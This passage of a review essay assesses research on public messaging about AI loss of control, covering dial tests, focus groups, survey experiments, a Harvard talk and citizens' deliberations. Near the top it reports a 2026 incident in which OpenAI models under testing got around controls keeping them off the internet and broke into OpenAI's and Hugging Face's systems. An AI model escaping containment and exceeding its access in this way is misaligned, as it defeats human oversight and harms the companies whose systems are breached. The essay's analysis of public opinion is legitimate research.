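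The dial scores are also hard to interpret. When the average fell during a message about companies replacing British workers, the researchers decided that listeners were objecting to the companies' plans, not to the message. They took the low scores for the message about runaway AI as a sign that it had not engaged listeners. But someone who hears that AI could escape human control might also turn the dial down because the idea is unpleasant.

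In the focus groups, people gave more direct reasons for dismissing the danger. One participant called the warning "scaremongering", and another thought anyone could just pull the plug.

Yet listeners liked a proposal to give Britain's AI Security Institute legal independence and the power to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. When the recording reached this proposal, the dial rose by 11 to 18 points in each of the researchers' six segments of the public. The message containing it finished at 72.2, six points above the one about runaway AI. Its wording was about keeping digital infrastructure safe, so people could support a way to stop dangerous AI without first accepting that AI might escape.

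### The Hugging Face incident

Seven months after the British survey, campaigners had a real case to point to. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an unusually automated cyberattack. It had already reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had attributed the breach to one of its own models.

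OpenAI had been testing, with weaker safeguards than usual, how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

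*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a breach that observers consider the first real-world case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited. Because people regained control, it does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, but it does meet the broader one in the European code of practice.

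Campaigners can use the incident to support opposing policies, so they have to choose which lesson to draw when they tell the story. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought it proved that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, and called for broad access to AI for everyone who defends computer systems. Someone who wants to tightly restrict access to the most powerful models could cite the same events.

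### Replacing executives' warnings with a real case

Engagious, a firm that runs focus groups, held two rounds of dial tests on AI risk in the United States, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that begins with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then moves to the Hugging Face incident, to future catastrophes, and finally to six rules:

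- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies report worrying incidents.
- Companies have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

In the first round, people supported these rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which makes sense because most of the rules also address other concerns. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is absurd may still want a say over a nearby data centre, or want to keep advanced chips from China, a concern that was stronger among conservatives than liberals. The kill switch addresses loss of control most directly, and a similar proposal was also popular in the AI Policy Institute's much larger June poll.

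Conservatives were more receptive to specific rules than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. These reactions fit the evidence from the Oxford experiment that support depends partly on whether people expect regulation to succeed.

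The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The argument from expert opinion also did badly in the AI Impacts polls, and executives are at a further disadvantage because they sell the product they warn about.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering. A real case gives people something to picture, which Trippenbach and colleagues thought was missing from warnings about an AI takeover.

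The result is promising, but the incident was not the only change. The second script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films. That admission alone may have made some sceptics more receptive. Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a more successful one that AI is dehumanising. The earlier claim hadn't persuaded AI users because they didn't think it applied to them. Removing the executives could also have helped with conservatives who dislike them.

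The groups were also small. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or their dial scores, but if each round had, for example, four groups of ten, two of them conservative, only 20 conservatives would have heard each script. If 8 of the 20 found catastrophe plausible in July and 14 of 20 did in August, the rise would be 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29 points. The true uncertainty would be greater because people in a focus group influence one another.

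Engagious also didn't test whether the order of the script matters. It had expected that starting with current problems would earn people's trust before the script turned to catastrophe, but it doesn't report trying a version that began with the Hugging Face incident. An experiment could use four scripts, each with or without the current problems and with either the executives or the incident. With 200 people per script, researchers could compare the 400 people who heard about current problems with the 400 who didn't, and use the same 800 people to compare the incident with the executives. That would be enough to detect a difference of about ten points in support for a rule.

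Engagious also tested an opposing script that was optimistic about health, food and the economy, but participants found many of its claims hard to believe. This suggests the case for safety rules could remain persuasive against some opposition, though a stronger opposing script would probably focus on doubts participants had raised themselves, about China or incompetent regulators.

### Messages that calm fears of a takeover

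The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises advocates on how to talk about social issues, wants to move the conversation away from an AI takeover. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends messages about bias and social justice, and counts it as a success when people stop talking about a takeover. In August 2026 the institute turned this advice into a toolkit for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*.

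The advice rests partly on survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. Across three waves, participants either read one of 32 short messages or, in the control group, went straight to the questions. Each group had about 225 people. The FrameWorks Institute combined the answers into scores from 0 to 100 and compared each message group's scores with the control group's. The table gives the main published effects.

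| Message | Belief | Change from control group |
|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI echoes the biases of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.0% and −3.2% |
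| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |

These changes are small. If the control group averaged 60, a 6.5% rise would take the score to about 64. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because the institute tested 32 messages and doesn't describe adjusting for the number of tests.

The institute also measured support for policies. In the first wave, for example, it asked about a federal department of AI and about halting AI development at existing companies until an independent assessment had addressed all concerns, which is clearly preventive regulation. Effects on policy support would have been more useful to campaigners, but all the published effects are on beliefs about bias and human involvement. They don't show whether better understanding of bias makes people want stricter rules.

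The evidence that the messages calm fears of a takeover comes mainly from interviews and six focus groups with a total of 36 people. Some participants said early on that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. Participants then read a definition saying that AI finds patterns in large amounts of data but "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". This seemed to reassure those who had been worried, and they began to talk about AI as a technology that people can control. Examples of biased decisions in policing, health insurance and child welfare also shifted discussion from existential threats to preventing harm.

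This is almost the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, since attention to immediate harms appears to displace fear of loss of control. But the moderator had just given the focus group something else to discuss, so the change of subject doesn't show that participants' fears had gone.

The definition also reassures people about consciousness, which the argument for loss of control doesn't assume, since an AI can have goals and competence without it. A campaigner who wants to talk about bias may be content to leave that aside, but one who wants support for a kill switch would weaken the case for it if people came to think that AI is already under control.

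The institute has a different objection to messages about misuse. It found that people tend to blame harm on "bad actors" and treat the technology as neutral, which makes them underestimate the need to regulate the industry. If so, a warning about terrorists using AI could score well in a MaxDiff test and still lead people to favour harsher punishment for criminals over safety tests for companies.

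All the survey experiments took place between July 2022 and March 2023, so some participants answered before ChatGPT was released. The last interviews were in August 2024, almost two years before the Hugging Face incident. Someone who has heard about models breaking into a company's systems may be less reassured to learn that the models aren't conscious.

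## Talks and citizens' deliberations

In March 2026, a Harvard audience came away more worried after an hour of talk and discussion about extinction from AI. Members of the public who spent a weekend or more studying AI in two deliberations came away with a more favourable view of it. These results are compatible because the deliberations were mostly about chatbots, jobs and privacy. Hardly any deliberation has asked ordinary people to consider loss of control.

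### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares summarised his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that large language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

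*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares attendees' answers to an anonymous survey taken before and after the event. Attendees estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 20–40%, which the analysis scored at its midpoint. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

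Participants' mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The paper's abstract instead gives the median, which rose from 50% to 70%, about three times as much as the mean. But estimates were recorded as the midpoints of ranges, so a few people moving up from the 40–60% range could have raised the median by 20 points.

The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the arguments.

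| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

It makes sense that an argument has the most effect on people who haven't heard it before. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with counterarguments such as the one about language models, but only two experts changed their answer, so there is little to explain. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds might have decided they hadn't known much about the subject. That would produce some of the same pattern.

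Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. This was the closest question to regulation in the survey, which had none about regulation itself.

### What the Harvard survey can't show

People who attend a talk on a book with that title are not typical. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers nearly the same question, the mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the extinction statement, less than half the share of the audience who agreed before Soares spoke. A more sceptical audience would have had more room to change their views, but also more reasons to resist the argument, so we can't tell whether the talk would have had a larger or smaller effect on a random sample.

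There was also no control group that heard a different talk and answered the same questions. Some people may have raised their estimate out of politeness to a speaker who was still in the room, although anonymity makes this less likely. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimate also tended to become more confident in it, which they take as evidence that beliefs really changed. The link was fairly weak (a correlation of 0.29), and someone who wanted to please the speaker might have raised both answers.

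Some evidence suggests that the talk had a real effect. In the main AI Impacts poll, which also asked people twice, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. At Harvard, 33% raised theirs and 7% lowered it, a difference that is much harder to attribute to careless answers. But another 40 attendees took only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed by the talk. If none of them changed their estimate, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey was 6.4 × 89 ÷ 129, or about 4.4 points.

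Finally, the two people on stage wrote the paper, and one of them had argued that evening for the conclusion the audience moved towards. They discuss most of these limitations and report that the experts moved the other way. Still, an independent researcher would have had less reason to put the median in the abstract, and might have asked the audience which policies they supported.

### How a deliberative poll works

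James Fishkin, a political scientist who now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. It is meant to show what the public would think if people had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Participedia's *America in One Room* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which has five steps:

1. Organisers recruit a random sample that resembles the population, and everyone answers a questionnaire.
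2. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups.
4. They put questions to a panel of experts who hold different views.
5. They answer the questionnaire again in private.

A control group answers both questionnaires without deliberating in between. Suppose that support for mandatory safety testing rises from 60% to 72% among participants, and from 60% to 65% in the control group because of a scandal in the news that week. The estimated effect of deliberating is 12 − 5 = 7 points. The Harvard survey had no control group, so its results can't be adjusted this way.

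This comparison only works if the two groups are alike, and a weekend of discussion takes a lot of participants' time. For a forum that Stanford ran with Meta in October 2023, YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans, of whom 1,357 were interested in taking part. It assigned 968 of these to the deliberation and 389 to the control group. Of those assigned, 41% of the deliberation group took part and 61% of the control group answered the final survey. Those who turned up may have been keener on AI than those who dropped out, and weighting the sample by characteristics such as age and education can't fully correct for that. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless describes the results as generalisable to the whole population.

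### More favourable views after discussing chatbots

The forum had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in its control groups. In every country, more participants thought AI had a positive impact after deliberating than before.

| Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 points |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 points |
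| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 points |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 points |

These are the changes among participants, without subtracting any change in the control groups.

In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. People can therefore learn about an immediate harm from a briefing and still become more positive about AI overall. Some participants may also have become more positive because they tried AI, since the share of Americans in the forum who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%.

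Chang and colleagues also compared people who had used chatbots with people who hadn't. In general, the two groups changed their views in the same direction and any gaps between them narrowed.

The forum's subjects did not include loss of control. Its 38 proposals came under 12 questions, such as whether chatbots should tell users that they are not human, act like humans, or be available for romantic relationships. One question was about how predictable a chatbot should be, but the concern was that an unpredictable one might offend people.

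### Support for rules after deliberation

Stanford has also run deliberations about law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from its Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes one from October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI act. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. At these sample sizes, the margin of error on the difference between the participants' final answers and the control group's is about nine points nationally and 18 in Colorado, so the Colorado comparison could detect only very large effects.

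The act regulates algorithms that make predictions and help decide, for example, who gets a job or a home. Participants discussed consumer rights and the legal duties of the companies that build and use these systems. The regulation is preventive in a sense, but it addresses immediate harms rather than loss of control, since a system that scores job applications isn't an agent that could escape human control.

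An earlier deliberation shows that discussion can make rules less popular. In July 2024, 430 first-time voters met in Washington, with another 250 in a control group. Support rose for the federal government preventing the sale or use of biased algorithms. But Fast and Liu report in *Youth and Technology* that support for requiring parental consent before under-16s can use social media fell from 55% to 39%. Support for an annual test of teenagers' digital literacy fell from 42% to 35%, and final support for a ban on notifications during school hours was 12%. Participants doubted that such rules would work and thought they restricted young people too much.

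The group's discussion of energy had a similar result. According to Participedia, support for environmental protection increased, but so did opposition to banning the sale of new petrol and diesel cars. Discussion may make people more attached to a goal and also more aware of a particular ban's drawbacks. If that applied to AI, deliberation might raise support for safety standards and lower it for a pause, but this is a guess. None of these rules was about loss of control, and young people could be expected to dislike restrictions on their own age group.

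In November 2025, Stanford brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent finalises an action. Approval gives users control over individual actions, such as a payment, but would do little about an agent that was trying to get around its restrictions. The lab's account of the forum doesn't mention that possibility.

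### The Swiss citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly also selects its members at random, but they write their own recommendations instead of only answering a questionnaire. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised one in French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. The assembly met for four days in November 2025.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains how the organisers chose the 40 members. They sent a questionnaire to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to attend. The organisers then chose the members from these volunteers by a weighted draw, which produced a group with a reasonable balance of ages, education and political views.

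Uncontrollable AI was a serious concern in that questionnaire. 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, more than said the same of job losses (59%) or biased decisions (50%), though fewer than for hacking and other malicious uses (81%). Respondents also chose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Protecting personal data came first, with 68%. Preventing "uncontrolled or dangerous AI" received 21.3% of all choices, which works out at about 40% of respondents, compared with about 17% for preventing unemployment and supporting workers. So when these people had to choose, the distant danger beat one of the most familiar immediate harms by more than two to one. (Only about a tenth of those contacted replied, and "dangerous" could include misuse.)

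On the first day, the members heard from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the AI Center, about the history of AI, how it works, the computing power and energy it needs, and open models. Two members of parliament discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. More expert hearings followed on the second day. The published programme doesn't list loss of control, although members could have raised it in their questions.

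They did take a position on human control. In their general message, they call AI a "good servant, bad master", reject AI making decisions in people's place, and ask for limits on AI systems' capacity to decide autonomously. The outcome they reject is close to "passive" loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI.

Yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals sets such a limit. They include a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, and a task force on cybercrime. The closest is a law with an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical criteria, though those criteria might or might not cover autonomy. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents "meaningful human control" as one of the proposals' central themes, but this theme is much clearer in the general message than in what the assembly asked politicians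 to do.

On average, the 39 members who completed an exit survey viewed AI more favourably by the end. The change was statistically significant, but there was no control group.

### The search for a deliberation on loss of control

Several other recent deliberations on AI focused on different subjects. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Gen(Z)AI* presents young Canadians' recommendations on subjects including information integrity, privacy and age checks. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that the 99 people who met in Edinburgh in spring 2026 discussed skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. In July, 400 first-time American voters deliberated on AI, immigration and elections, but the Hoover Institution's account covers how they found the experience, not what they concluded about AI.

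The Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public which AI risks should take priority in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). It found that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. They also wanted to avoid relying too much on technology that "we do not understand", a concern that overlaps with passive loss of control. An AI that resists shutdown is a different problem, because people could understand the danger and still be unable to stop it.

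At least one group did discuss that problem. In Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, a participant called Nitin argues for some means of prevention now, because people may not be able to stop a superintelligence later. Another complains that even the most knowledgeable people who want to stop AI can't suggest a feasible way to do it. The discussion had no random sample or before-and-after survey, so it can't show how the public would respond. The project behind it seems to have recognised the need for something more representative. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) recommends a permanent global assembly of members chosen by lot and given carefully vetted information.

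The idea has since gained better-known supporters. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and governments. They argue that companies and countries would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. That trust requires a way to verify what each is doing and a witness they all believe. The assembly would have to consider loss of control, but nobody has held it yet.

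### Who writes the briefing

Organisers of deliberative polls have their briefing materials reviewed for balance. For the four-country forum, an advisory committee vetted the materials and supplied many of the experts. Policy experts from both main parties prepared and vetted the booklet for the first-time voters. For the forum on AI agents, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of the reviewers also sat on the expert panels, so anything they overlooked in the booklet could also be missing from the panels' answers.

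These checks are better at catching an unfair sentence than a missing subject, because a reviewer who receives 38 proposals about chatbots will ask whether those 38 are fair rather than look for what was left out. Whoever commissions the event usually chooses the subject. Meta makes chatbots, and its forum was about how chatbots should behave. It also worked with Stanford on the forums in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*, where 550 Americans and Indians discussed privacy and wearable AI devices. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in the initiative on agents. Their involvement does not mean the results are wrong, but a company has good reason to ask the public about its products and much less reason to ask whether it should be building more powerful AI at all.

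The Swiss assembly had no such sponsor, but it had a similar problem. The AI Center organised the assembly, helped fund it, and supplied the main expert. One of the assembly's proposals is lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example of a recipient. Members may well have wanted more research anyway. They rated the center's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could judge only what they heard and could not have noticed arguments that were left out.

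Having an opponent help with the wording is a stronger check. In 2024, the AI Policy Institute and an economist who opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, on the safety of large AI models, agreed on the wording of a poll about the bill. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten of the state's voters still supported it. Someone who fears loss of control and someone who thinks it is a fantasy could write a briefing in the same way, and each could insist on including the weakest point in the other's case.

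They would soon disagree about how much space each side should get. Equal space might suggest that a catastrophe is about as likely as not, which few experts believe. Dividing the space according to expert opinion would require agreement on who counts as an expert. The choice could matter a great deal, because a few lines of objections seem to have lowered people's estimates in the AI Impacts polls.

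A citizens' deliberation doesn't have to ask participants for the probability of losing control of AI. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and that this doesn't normally require them to diagnose a technical problem. A briefing could give the range of expert estimates, explain why they differ, and ask what precautions would be reasonable. This seems right, though the range would still influence the answer, because people would probably want stricter rules for a 10% risk than for a risk of one in 10 million.

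A briefing can also introduce the subject without mentioning extinction. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), which gives people information before asking for their views, starts its questionnaire with problems in AI programs that people already use. The first is a small failure of control, in which programs violated regulations "though they were not instructed to do so". The others include biased decisions and wrong answers.

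Leaving loss of control out of a deliberation can mislead people who read the results, even when the rest of the materials are fair. A politician who reads the 20 Swiss proposals could easily conclude that citizens don't worry about uncontrollable AI, although about 40% of the people who answered the questionnaire had made it one of their two priorities. The members chose their own five issues after two days of briefings in which loss of control wasn't a listed subject. They may still have considered it and decided that other issues mattered more.

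Adding superintelligence to an assembly's agenda would also leave less time for jobs or privacy, because an assembly has only a few days. The distraction hypothesis predicts a similar effect on a larger scale. Organisers could measure this by giving a chapter on loss of control to half of the discussion groups, chosen at random, and a chapter on another AI risk to the rest. With 400 participants, they could detect a difference of somewhat more than ten points in support for a rule, or in concern about bias, provided the groups didn't discuss the chapters with each other.
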